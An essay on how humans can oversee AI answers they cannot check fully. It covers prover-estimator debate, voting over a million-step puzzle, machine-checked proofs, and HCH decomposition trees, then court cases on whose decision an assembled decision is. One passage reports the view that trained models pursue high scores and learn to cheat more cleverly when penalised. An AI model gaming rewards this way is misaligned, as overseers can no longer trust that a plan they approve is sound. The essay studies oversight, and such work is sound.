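In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. A human judges the claim at the end of the chain. The prover gains points when the estimator's probabilities turn out to be inconsistent in the direction the prover predicted, and also for agreeing with the estimator's opinion of the original question. The estimator loses as many points as the prover gains.

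Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that they are not all true. If the prover picks a subclaim and objects that 90% is too low, the objection is probably correct, but it earns the prover very little because 90% was nearly right. The estimator has rejected the false answer without identifying the false subclaim.

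The main theorem in the July 2026 version has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds and ρ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors.

- **An honest prover can do well.** If it can answer every subquestion correctly and its argument is stable, its expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does.
- **A dishonest prover cannot do well on average.** For any prover there is an estimator, using not much more computation, that limits the prover's average payoff to $P/\rho^{d+1}$ plus a small margin, where P is the probability that the prover's answer is correct.

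A prover that is right half the time therefore has an expected reward only about half that of one that is always right, so training it to win should teach it to answer correctly. The second part holds even when the prover uses an unstable argument full of claims that nobody can settle.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, which gives a ρ of 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 100% chance that one of them is wrong.

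The difference greatly affects how many debates are needed for a useful training signal, because that number grows roughly as $\rho^d$. With three rounds, the drug argument needs about 64 debates and the chain needs about a million. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the prover has to split each claim into only a few subclaims. If the only argument the prover can find is too sensitive, the method tends to reject it, even if it is correct.

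Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct the theorem after releasing it. Their first definition of stability used the wrong kind of probabilities, and three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected result still holds only on average, so it does not guarantee that the judge can tell who is right in any particular debate. It also applies to debaters that have trained until neither can do better, which real training might not achieve.

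If the method works, it gives people a good reason to believe the answer. But the human has judged only one small claim at the bottom of one branch, and confidence in the rest comes from the training incentives. A council that relied on such an answer could say that the system had been rewarded for being right, but not that anyone had approved the reasoning.

### A million correct moves

A much more encouraging case is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that was already far from the best available. Each call received the current position,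 the previous move and the strategy, and returned one move and the new position. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

A model that errs once in a thousand moves would normally have no chance of this. Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer each step several times and accepted a move once it was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, the correct move wins with probability

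$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If p is 0.999 and the system requires a lead of three votes, it picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, so it has roughly a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle. If p is 0.99, the chance is only 34%, but requiring a lead of four votes raises it to 99%. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting. Voting therefore avoids the discouraging result of the hundred-step argument, which assumed a single judge for each step.

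Correcting errors by voting depends on the votes being fairly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, however, more steps than expected began with two wrong votes, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format helped, since these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong.

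Voting also works only if there is a correct move that the model can usually recognise. The strategy that the researchers included in every prompt provided one. They distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out) and say they tested only execution. In preliminary experiments, agents also voted on how to split a task, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, though that task has exact answers too.

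The strategy in the prompts works for any even number of disks. Such a strategy usually moves the smallest disk one peg in the same direction every other turn, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. With three disks, all seven moves are legal and follow the rule, but the stack ends up on the middle peg. A voter who saw only the rule and one position would approve every move, and a larger majority would not help. The mistake is in the choice of plan, which none of the voters has to judge.

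Meyerson and colleagues suggest that splitting tasks this finely could make AI safer, because each agent sees and controls so little. That would make it harder for an agent to do harm on purpose, but an agent that can't see the plan also can't object to it.

### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematical proofs are the best case for local approval, even though they are the hardest case for the arithmetic. A single wrong step can ruin a proof, so in the terms of Brown-Cohen and colleagues it is as unstable as an argument can be. Yet in 2026 AI systems produced enormous proofs that mathematicians could trust before anyone had read them through.

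Proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in complete detail, make this possible. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, both with Lean versions. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant, but the proofs establish that there is none for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

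A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge had released an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean. The risk of error doesn't build up from line to line as it does with human judges, because the rules preserve truth and the same kernel applies them everywhere. If it did build up, no one could trust a proof of that length. The remaining doubt is whether the kernel is sound, and that hardly depends on how long the proof is.

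People can reduce this doubt by using several checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof passed a check by Lean's kernel on the day of its release, and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. This was a sensible precaution because, according to Breitner (2026) in *Riemann con leche*, AI models had become so good at finding bugs that a short burst of them turned up in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Breitner responded by building a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and people used it, among others, on the Riemann proof.

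Valid steps guarantee the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may differ from the theorem they had in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop*, considers this more serious than bugs. For example, Lean accepts a proof that subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result, because its subtraction on natural numbers returns zero whenever the true result would be negative. Every step is valid, but a reader who took the minus sign in its everyday sense would believe something false.

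This is why the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions for trusting the proof, two of which concern the statement. Experts had already examined the formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. People had to read a short statement very carefully, but machines could check the 17 million lines for them.

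Someone who relies on a proof also has to know which question it settles. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's machine-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem. Under both statements, a smooth flow can break down when an outside force is allowed to act on the fluid. Whether a flow can break down without such a force is a separate question. An engineer who heard only that "the equations break down" could misapply the result even if the proof is correct.

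In a typical decomposition tree, people judge the steps and perhaps nobody judges the whole. With a machine-checked proof, a program checks the steps, and people who understand the subject judge the conclusion. If a program verified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians could therefore knowingly accept it as a theorem even if none of them ever followed the whole proof.

### Where local approval is enough

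Approval of every step reliably amounts to approval of the answer when correct steps cannot produce a wrong answer and the person at each step can recognise a correct one. Formal proofs meet both conditions, and so do long routine procedures like the disk puzzle, as long as somebody has checked the plan. Arguments that rest on a lot of separate evidence, like the one about the drug, nearly meet them, since individual judges can make mistakes without changing the result, provided they don't all make the same one.

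Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims with debate for less exact ones. That could work for a question such as whether a bridge can carry a given load, where the answer depends partly on calculation and partly on evidence about rust. Someone would still have to judge whether the calculation describes the actual bridge.

Local approval is least reliable when the meaning of a step depends on the rest of the task, as it did with the dance, or when the answer depends on something that no step mentions. The advice about the old bridge can go wrong in the second way even if both workers are right. Suppose the bridge is unsafe and ambulances have another route, but that route crosses a smaller bridge that can't carry the lorries a closure would divert. Both workers have answered correctly, and the overseer has applied the both-yes rule correctly, yet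 the town should not close the old bridge to all traffic without doing something about the lorries. More careful workers, or three workers on each question, would give the same advice with greater confidence, because no question in the tree covers the lorries.

A councillor who saw the recommendation might think of the lorries and decide that the both-yes rule was too simple. People often reconsider a premise they accepted too quickly when they see that it leads to a conclusion they can't accept. Workers who never see the conclusion can't do this, and some of them might have withdrawn their approval if they had seen it. So even when every step is sound by its own standards, their approvals don't amount to approval of the answer.

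## What the person at the top of the tree controls

Unlike the workers, the top-level overseer sees both the council's question and the answer, so if anyone inside the tree can decide the answer, it should be this person. The overseer has four powers: to interpret the question, to choose the first subquestions, to combine the replies, and to refuse to answer. In some trees, these powers give the overseer very little control over the answer.

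### The four powers

"Should we close the old bridge?" could mean closing it to lorries or to everyone, for the winter or for good. An overseer who picks one of these readings has decided a lot before any worker starts. The overseer has no such choice if an Overseer's Manual defines "close", or if the question has only one reading, as "Does white win from this position?" does. The overseer's reading has no effect unless the overseer conveys it to the workers. If the overseer means lorries but asks only "Is the old bridge unsafe?", worker A may answer about pedestrians instead.

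The choice of first subquestions matters because people in the tree consider only what somebody asks about. An overseer who had asked whether the other route could carry the diverted lorries would have avoided the bad advice that two correct replies produced. The overseer doesn't have this choice if a lookup table lists the subquestions. An overseer can also delegate the choice. Joe Collman suggested that the person at the top of HCH should not split a complex question, but pass it on unaltered to something like a scientific community of copies, in which teams try different approaches and criticise each other's work. This protects the tree from one person's bad split, but the overseer then chooses only who does the splitting.

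How much the overseer decides when combining the replies depends on the instructions. Without any, the overseer could use any of the 16 possible rules for turning two yes-or-no replies into a yes-or-no answer. An overseer who has to apply the both-yes rule has no choice, and a line of code could do the same job. Even an overseer who is free to choose the rule can't respond to information the replies leave out. Worker A's "yes" looks the same whether the worker expects the bridge to collapse this winter or has noticed a loose handrail.

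Longer replies help only if the overseer can use them. A hundred pages of unfamiliar engineering may help the overseer no more than a single word. *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training "oversight assistants", AI models that study other models and report to people in terms they can act on. Steinhardt would like to ask them whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer or was a justification added afterwards. An overseer who knew this about worker A's reply would have a reason to give it more or less weight.

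An overseer can also decline to answer, unless the system accepts only "yes" or "no" from the top. In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, Vaniver suggested that workers could do something similar by passing back a message that they could not make progress. The effect of an overseer's declining depends on what happens without an answer. The old bridge stays open unless somebody closes it, so declining to answer has the same effect as advising that it stay open.

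### One day out of three million years

The ten-level tree that cousin_it asked Christiano about shows how little of the work the overseer does. The exact number of one-day tasks is

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = 1{,}111{,}111{,}111.$$

The overseer does one of the tasks in the tree, and ninety per cent of them are on the bottom level. Each of the ten replies that reach the overseer summarizes about 304,000 years of work, and in an eight-hour day the overseer can spend at most 48 minutes on each.

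If Christiano was right that such a tree could reach general relativity, an overseer who started the day knowing no calculus would read ten replies about curved spacetime that same day. They could check whether the replies contradicted each other and perhaps notice an obvious gap, but they probably could not judge which reply had the better physics.

The overseer may still have far more influence than one day's work suggests. If the overseer words one subquestion badly, a tenth of the tree, or 304,000 years of effort, goes into answering the wrong question, whereas the same mistake one level above the bottom wastes a single day.

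### Changing the overseer, a reply, or everyone

One way to compare these kinds of influence is to change one part of the bridge tree at a time and see whether the answer changes. Nobody has run this as an experiment, so the effects here are inferred from how the tree works. The starting case is the one in which both workers reply yes and the overseer recommends closure.

Suppose first that a new overseer takes over after the replies have arrived. The answer stays the same if the both-yes rule is part of the instructions, and probably even if overseers can choose their own rule. Five of the six rules under which a "yes" never counts against closing the bridge would close it when both replies are yes.

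| Overseer's rule | Both replies yes | Unsafe, but no other route |
|---|---|---|
| Always close | Close | Close |
| Close if either reply is yes | Close | Close |
| Close if the bridge is unsafe | Close | Close |
| Close if ambulances have another route | Close | Keep open |
| Close only if both replies are yes | Close | Keep open |
| Never close | Keep open | Keep open |

The new overseer would change the answer only if they never closed bridges or refused to act on two one-word replies. In the last column, where the replies conflict, half of the rules close the bridge and half keep it open, so it matters much more who the overseer is.

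With the original overseer still in place, changing either worker's reply to "no" keeps the bridge open under the both-yes rule, however wise the overseer is.

Finally, suppose we replace the person at every node, so that all three participants are copies of a relaxed engineer instead of a cautious one. Worker A might now call the bridge safe because only heavy lorries are at risk. Worker B might accept a detour that the cautious engineer would have ruled out. The overseer might not ask about ambulances at all. Any part of the reasoning could change, and so could the answer.

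The contrast can be extreme in a deep tree. If a tree has ten levels of Hughs, and everyone above the bottom asks three subquestions and goes with the majority, there are 19,683 Hughs on the bottom level. Each of them judges a separate borderline matter, and Hugh tends to say yes to 55% of such matters. If each of three replies is yes with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is yes with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. One round raises 55% to about 57%, the next raises it to 61%, and after nine rounds the answer at the top is yes with probability 99.9998%.

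| Change to the tree | Chance that the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9998% |
| Someone else at the top, who also follows the majority | 99.9998% |
| One bottom-level Hugh always says no | Almost exactly 99.9998% |
| Everyone is a person who says yes to 45% of borderline matters | 0.0002% |

A single bottom-level reply changes the answer only if the two replies alongside it disagree in all nine rounds, which has a chance of about one in 20 million. But changing everyone's habits by ten percentage points reverses the answer almost every time. Hugh's character can therefore determine the answer from an HCH tree even though what he does at the top hardly affects it. When cousin_it asked what the ten-level tree could achieve, Christiano began his reply with "Depends on the human."

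The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a comic example in which copies of himself fill every node. He expected them to politely refuse to take part, so the tree's output might be "lol nope". A single Wentworth at the top of a tree of Hughs would have the same result, because one refusal there is enough. The person at the top can therefore prevent the tree from giving an answer, even if they would never have produced a different one.

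Political scientists compare the power of voters in a similar way. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure, starts by counting the combinations of other people's votes in which one voter's choice decides the result. Under the both-yes rule, each worker is decisive in one case out of two, when the other worker says yes. An overseer who has to apply the rule is never decisive. If the overseer may also veto a closure, the bridge closes only when all three people agree. Each of them is then decisive in one case out of four, so by this measure the overseer has as much power over the closure as either worker.

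The measure treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, which can be badly misleading. In the tree of majorities, it gives each Hugh on the bottom level a 1 in 512 chance of being decisive, while his actual habits imply a chance of 1 in 20 million. It also treats voters as separate people, although copies of Hugh all change together if Hugh changes. Replacing everyone at once accounts for this, but that test also has weaknesses. Its result depends on the replacement, since a near twin of Hugh might change nothing. If a question has a provable answer, any two competent people should produce the same one. Replacing every worker would also change little where a manual sets all the standards.

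A test that changes the overseer but keeps the replies understates the overseer's influence, because a different overseer might have asked different subquestions. A person can also determine an answer without deciding it, just as a witness's poor eyesight may determine the verdict in a trial.

### What the overseer cannot delegate

Wentworth's more serious objection to HCH centred on the subquestions, and he based it partly on working in and around organisations as they tried to grow. He argued that if the overseer's first message doesn't convey what the overseer wants, nobody lower down can correct it, because only the overseer knows what they wanted, so more workers will only pursue the wrong aim more thoroughly.

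In his view, the trouble starts before anyone splits the question, because a question written in English is already an imperfect substitute for what the person had in mind. He pointed to software companies, where a manager can explain a whole, undivided project in reasonable detail and the programmers still build the wrong thing.

Wentworth made a related argument about expertise. Someone who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fake might ask another person to choose. But they then have to know whether that person can recognise an expert, which takes much the same knowledge as recognising one themselves. Asking a third person to judge the second repeats the problem. He thought this also applied to checking the tree itself. An overseer who doesn't know which questions matter can't tell by watching whether the people in the tree are asking them.

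Wentworth's everyday example was a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. Even if both did their best, he expected the contract to be much better if the owner, who knows the business, also had legal expertise. He thought businesses had no good general solution to this problem, despite having had centuries and plenty of financial reasons to find one.

Collman replied that a tree of copies has remedies that would be impractical for a company. Workers could ask about ambiguities at every step and use pointers to look back at the question their own came from. More than 99% of the tree's effort could go to checking. Wentworth answered that this would happen only if the person at the top decided on it, and that this person would also have to work out how to make the checking useful. The person could ask their copies which questions they had missed, but he saw no reason to expect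 a complete list.

Collman accepted that nobody could list in advance everything the humans would need to do. He said this was the reason for having humans in the system, and he was fairly confident that a hand-picked team with a couple of weeks and access to HCH would manage. He conceded that the objection was more plausible against training methods such as iterated amplification, which have to limit checking, than against ideal HCH.

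Other critics questioned the comparison with companies. Wei Dai pointed out that real employees have different interests and that employers have to pay them. In economists' models of organisations, most of the waste comes from people wanting different things. Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but thought Wentworth had not explained why shared aims and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house during the Covid pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The housemates trusted one another to report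 their risks honestly, so the charge was mainly a quick way for each person to learn how much their plans would burden the others. Wei Dai accepted that such information takes a lot of work to gather, but replied that this matters less in a tree with free labour.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that if the same AI model works at every node, its developers can teach it an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth agreed, but said that if this was what would make HCH succeed, it should be much more prominent in the proposals, and researchers should be testing it on people.

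These replies seem to answer Wentworth's point about the first message better than his point about expertise. A copy of Hugh will usually guess what Hugh means by "unsafe" more accurately than a stranger would, and can ask when unsure, provided the overseer is available to reply. But the copies share Hugh's gaps in knowledge. If Hugh can't recognise a competent bridge engineer, his copies can't either, unless one of them can learn how in the time allowed.

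### Signing off on a plan one cannot follow

Christiano described the overseer's predicament in a 2018 podcast interview. Suppose an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument no human can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, he said, they permanently give up a large range of what the AI could do for them.

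He hoped debate between AI systems would avoid this choice. But when he imagined a judge who knows no calculus listening to two quantum physicists argue about an experiment, he called it "an incredibly intimidating prospect". He could still picture it working, though the judge would never form a reasonable model of the physics.

A veto improves the answers only as far as the overseer can tell good ones from bad. Suppose one plan in ten is bad. If an overseer can't tell which, and rejects a fifth of all plans to be careful, one in ten of the accepted plans will still be bad. An overseer with the same formal power to refuse, who catches half of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, reduces that share to about 5.5%.

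Refusing can also have consequences too serious to accept. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano about AI systems that may soon be much better than people at almost everything. Christiano worried that slowing down would have serious downsides, partly because someone might steal a system that its developers were holding back for safety reasons. He also thought no single current approach was more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

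80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises lectures by the thinker in its title, who argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If an overseer reads a plan from such a model and finds nothing wrong, that is weaker evidence that the plan is sound than the overseer might think.

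### Whether a question and a veto are enough

We often say people decided things they could not have worked out themselves. A patient can decide to have an operation without being able to follow what the surgeon will do, and a homeowner can approve an architect's drawings without calculating the load on each beam. If deciding required understanding every step, hardly anyone would decide anything complicated. An overseer seems to be in much the same position if they chose the question, know that a tree will answer it, and can stop the answer from taking effect.

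The argument is most persuasive for a yes-or-no question whose consequences the overseer understands. If closing the bridge would add nine minutes to an ambulance journey, the overseer can judge whether that delay is acceptable without checking the inspection report. Rejecting the closure also settles the matter, because the bridge stays open.

This argument is less persuasive when the question is open. If the council asks what the town should do about crossing the river, the tree might return any of a thousand plans, and an overseer who rejects one has not chosen among the other 999. They could keep rejecting plans until they liked one, but that would favour whichever plan most appealed to someone who couldn't check it. The overseer may not have chosen the question either, as in the bridge example, where the council asked it.

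The comparison with the patient is also weaker than it looks. A patient can get a second opinion from another surgeon and find out how often the operation succeeds. Someone overseeing a tree that works on a new kind of problem may have no independent expert to ask and no record of earlier results. If their only reason for closing the bridge is that the tree recommended it, all they have decided is to trust the tree. To count as having decided whether to close the bridge, they should at least be able to say what would have made them keep it open.

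## How courts decide whose decision an assembled decision is

Like an overseer who trusts the tree and signs off on its advice, ministers and heads of agencies have long signed decisions that their staff put together. People who lost out have gone to court to argue that the signer never really decided. Judges have used several tests to settle these disputes, and who counts as the decider in the bridge tree depends on which test is used.

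### The one who decides must hear

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates that agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. An examiner had taken the testimony, and an Acting Secretary had listened to the lawyers' arguments. The Secretary then signed the order, which referred to "careful consideration of the entire record". In fifty lawsuits, the agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

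In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock market agencies alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The statute let him set rates only after a "full hearing", and the US Supreme Court held that the agencies had not had one if the allegation was true. "The one who decides must hear", wrote Chief Justice Hughes. Assistants could make inquiries, an examiner could take evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it. But the officer who made the findings had to consider and appraise the evidence behind them, and the order's statement that he had done so was not proof.

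The Court distinguished this from delegation. If the Assistant Secretary had heard the arguments, found the facts and made the order, the only question would have been whether he had the authority. Instead, he only heard the arguments, and an official who had not heard them took responsibility for the order. The government's case implied that the power belonged to the department as a whole, so one official could examine the evidence and another could make the findings. The Court rejected this because an official who had heard nothing could then overrule the findings of one who had.

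The bridge tree divides the work in the way the Court objected to. The workers saw the evidence but did not recommend closure, and the overseer recommended it without seeing the evidence. If a similar statute governed bridges and the overseer had the power to close them, the closure would probably be invalid. Longer replies might make it valid, since subordinates may sift evidence, but a bare "yes" gives the overseer a finding without the evidence for it. The overseer could also read the report and the map.

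That remedy would not work for the ten-level tree, where nobody could read the work behind even one reply. The Court did not say how much an official has to read. It also limited its rule to proceedings that resemble a trial, like the rate-setting in that case. Closing a bridge might instead count as ordinary executive action.

### What a court will not ask

The case returned to the Supreme Court several times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court held the 1933 order void because the agencies had not received the full hearing. The Secretary then set new rates for 1933 to 1937, because a court still held more than half a million dollars in disputed charges. When the agencies challenged the new rates, the district court let them question him about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. He had met with the examiner several times and disregarded a memorandum from an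 official who raised points in the agencies' favour.

In 1941 the US Supreme Court upheld the new rates and said the Secretary should never have faced this questioning. Justice Frankfurter compared him to a judge, whose responsibility would suffer if the losing side could question him about how he had reached his judgment. The Court was willing to assume that Cabinet officers are "men of conscience and intellectual discipline". So it required an official to consider the evidence but protected him from questions about how he had reasoned.

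A decomposition tree would make part of this easier to check. A stored record shows what reached the overseer, so a court could tell without questioning the overseer that the inspection report never arrived. The record would not show whether the overseer thought about the two replies or merely passed on the result. If the overseer were a model, experts could run it again with different replies and see what changed. The 1941 decision protects the independence of officials and judges, and there seems to be little reason for a court to extend that protection to a model.

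### When an official's act is the minister's own

British courts have mostly been more willing to treat a decision as someone's own even if that person never considered it. During the Second World War, an official in the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory under a power that regulations gave to the Commissioners of Works. In *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected the company's argument that a commissioner should have decided personally. In a passage that the UK Supreme Court quotes in *R v Adams* (2020), Lord Greene observed that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one, and that government could not operate if a minister had to consider every one of the thousands of requisitions.

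Carltona permits delegation and also treats the official's decision as the minister's own. In a 2015 case about prisoners, the UK Supreme Court described an official's decision as constitutionally the decision of the minister. If a transport minister had the power to close bridges and the overseer were an official in the ministry, the closure would legally be the minister's decision, even if the minister had never heard of the town. However, Lord Greene had "responsible officials" in mind, and it is not obvious that a worker hired online for one question, or a model, is one of them.

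The Adams case concerned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, whom the authorities detained without trial in Northern Ireland in 1973. The law allowed an interim custody order "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person is suspected of involvement in terrorism. A junior minister signed the order, and both sides assumed that the Secretary of State had not considered the case himself. Adams tried to escape twice and received sentences of 18 months and three years. In 2009 he learned that a government lawyer had concluded in 1974 that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to consider the matter personally.

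The Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions. Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording of the law, which dealt with making an order and signing it in separate paragraphs. Junior ministers could sign an order, but it was still an order "of the Secretary of State", so the Secretary of State had to have made it. He also considered how serious the power was, since it could keep a person in custody indefinitely without a trial. Making each decision personally would not have been an impossible burden, because a later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, considered every such order himself. Lord Kerr contrasted this with an earlier case in which the courts had let junior ministers set the minimum terms of life sentences. Those prisoners had been convicted after a trial, and there were 274 of them to consider in 1990 alone.

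Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* suggests that government may need to rethink a general assumption that officials can act for ministers unless a statute clearly rules it out. Paul Daly (*Escape from Carltona?*, Administrative Law Matters, 2020) thinks the result fits the earlier cases and expects it to have little effect.

Lord Kerr's considerations conflict when applied to the trees that safety researchers have in mind. A question that would take one person thousands of years is far more work than the overseer could do alone, which favours letting others decide in the overseer's name. But many of these questions are very serious, which favours the overseer deciding personally.

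Two further cases limit what a superior can hand over. In the 2015 prison case, a rule allowed prolonged segregation only with the Secretary of State's authority, which senior staff at the prisons had been giving. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015) explains that the rule protected prisoners from the local management, so it could work only if officials independent of the prison considered each case. Carltona therefore did not apply. By the same reasoning, if the law requires the council to review the overseer's recommendation, the overseer cannot do the review for the council.

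The other case reached Australia's High Court in 2023. A minister had a personal power to help visa applicants when the public interest justified it. The minister told officials to close any case they thought had no "unique or exceptional circumstances". According to Administrative Law Matters, the court held that this let the officials make the decisive judgment about the public interest, although the minister could have given them objective criteria for sorting cases.

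This is a useful legal parallel to the Overseer's Manual. An instruction to refer every bridge rated below 20 tonnes leaves Bob little to decide, so the judgment remains with whoever wrote the instruction. If he is told to refer only exceptional bridges, Bob makes the judgment, because he has to decide which bridges are exceptional, even though the instruction looks just as much like a rule.

### A letter that nobody meant to send

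In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. An officer, Celantano, discussed the debt with both of them, then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, which Celantano did not read before it went out. According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge.

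Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later said that it had never agreed to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of it. Pintarich argued that the letter had already settled the matter.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, required a decision to have both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. They agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would clear the whole debt. But Celantano had not reached any conclusion about cancelling the interest, and he wrongly thought he had no authority to cancel so much. The judges accepted that the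 result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare.

Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay. The majority treated the interest as a separate matter that needed its own conclusion. This part of the judgment matters most for a tree because, by the majority's reasoning, the workers' separate conclusions about safety and ambulances do not add up to a conclusion that the bridge should close. An overseer who thinks about both replies and recommends closure has reached that conclusion. If a line of code applies the both-yes rule and posts the notice, nobody has reached it, so there is no decision to close the bridge even though the town has a closure notice.

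Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether Celantano's conduct was within the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano passed this test because he was handling a request he had been given and had the authority to grant, whereas a tax demand from a dog catcher would fail it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. Nobody could rely on such letters if officials could disown them by pointing to their private thoughts.

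Kerr also doubted such cases would stay rare. Several Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and some statutes treated a computer program's decision as the agency's own. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to allow for decisions made "independently of human mental input". On his approach, the automatic notice about the bridge would probably be the council's decision, since the council set up the system and the notice went out in its name.

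The majority did not require a mental process in every context. In an earlier case they discussed, a shire received two applications to hold a beach polo tournament at the same place and time. By granting one, the shire had also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had considered the refusal. A council that closes the old bridge to all traffic might likewise have decided to send lorries over the smaller bridge, although no question in the tree mentioned lorries. But applying the polo case to the bridge is speculative, because the majority confined that case to its unusual facts and to laws about which decisions people can have reviewed.

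### When the score is the decision

European data protection law has gone further by treating a step before the final choice as the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores for how likely people are to make their payments. A bank refused a loan to a person known in court as OQ, who wanted more information about the score behind the refusal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA's calculation would have been only preparation for it.

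In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the score can itself be the decision. According to the law firm Michalsons' summary, this is so when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court reasoned that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", and that treating the score as only preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in legal protection, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the court left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the bank's decision to refuse OQ and, if so, whether an exception made the scoring lawful.

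Article 22 protects individuals, so it would not cover closing a bridge to everybody. It could cover permits for the few drivers still allowed to cross. If a tree of models rated each applicant and the council refused nearly everyone with a low rating, the rating would be the decision. Whoever ran the tree would be responsible for it, even though a council employee signed every refusal.

The same idea applies loosely to the original bridge tree. Under the both-yes rule, a "no" from worker A settles the matter alone, much like a low credit score, so it would count as the decision. A "yes" does not settle the matter, so it would count only as a step towards a decision, even though worker A does the same work and knows equally little in both cases.

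The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision about someone as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement has to consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. When a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation has to tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

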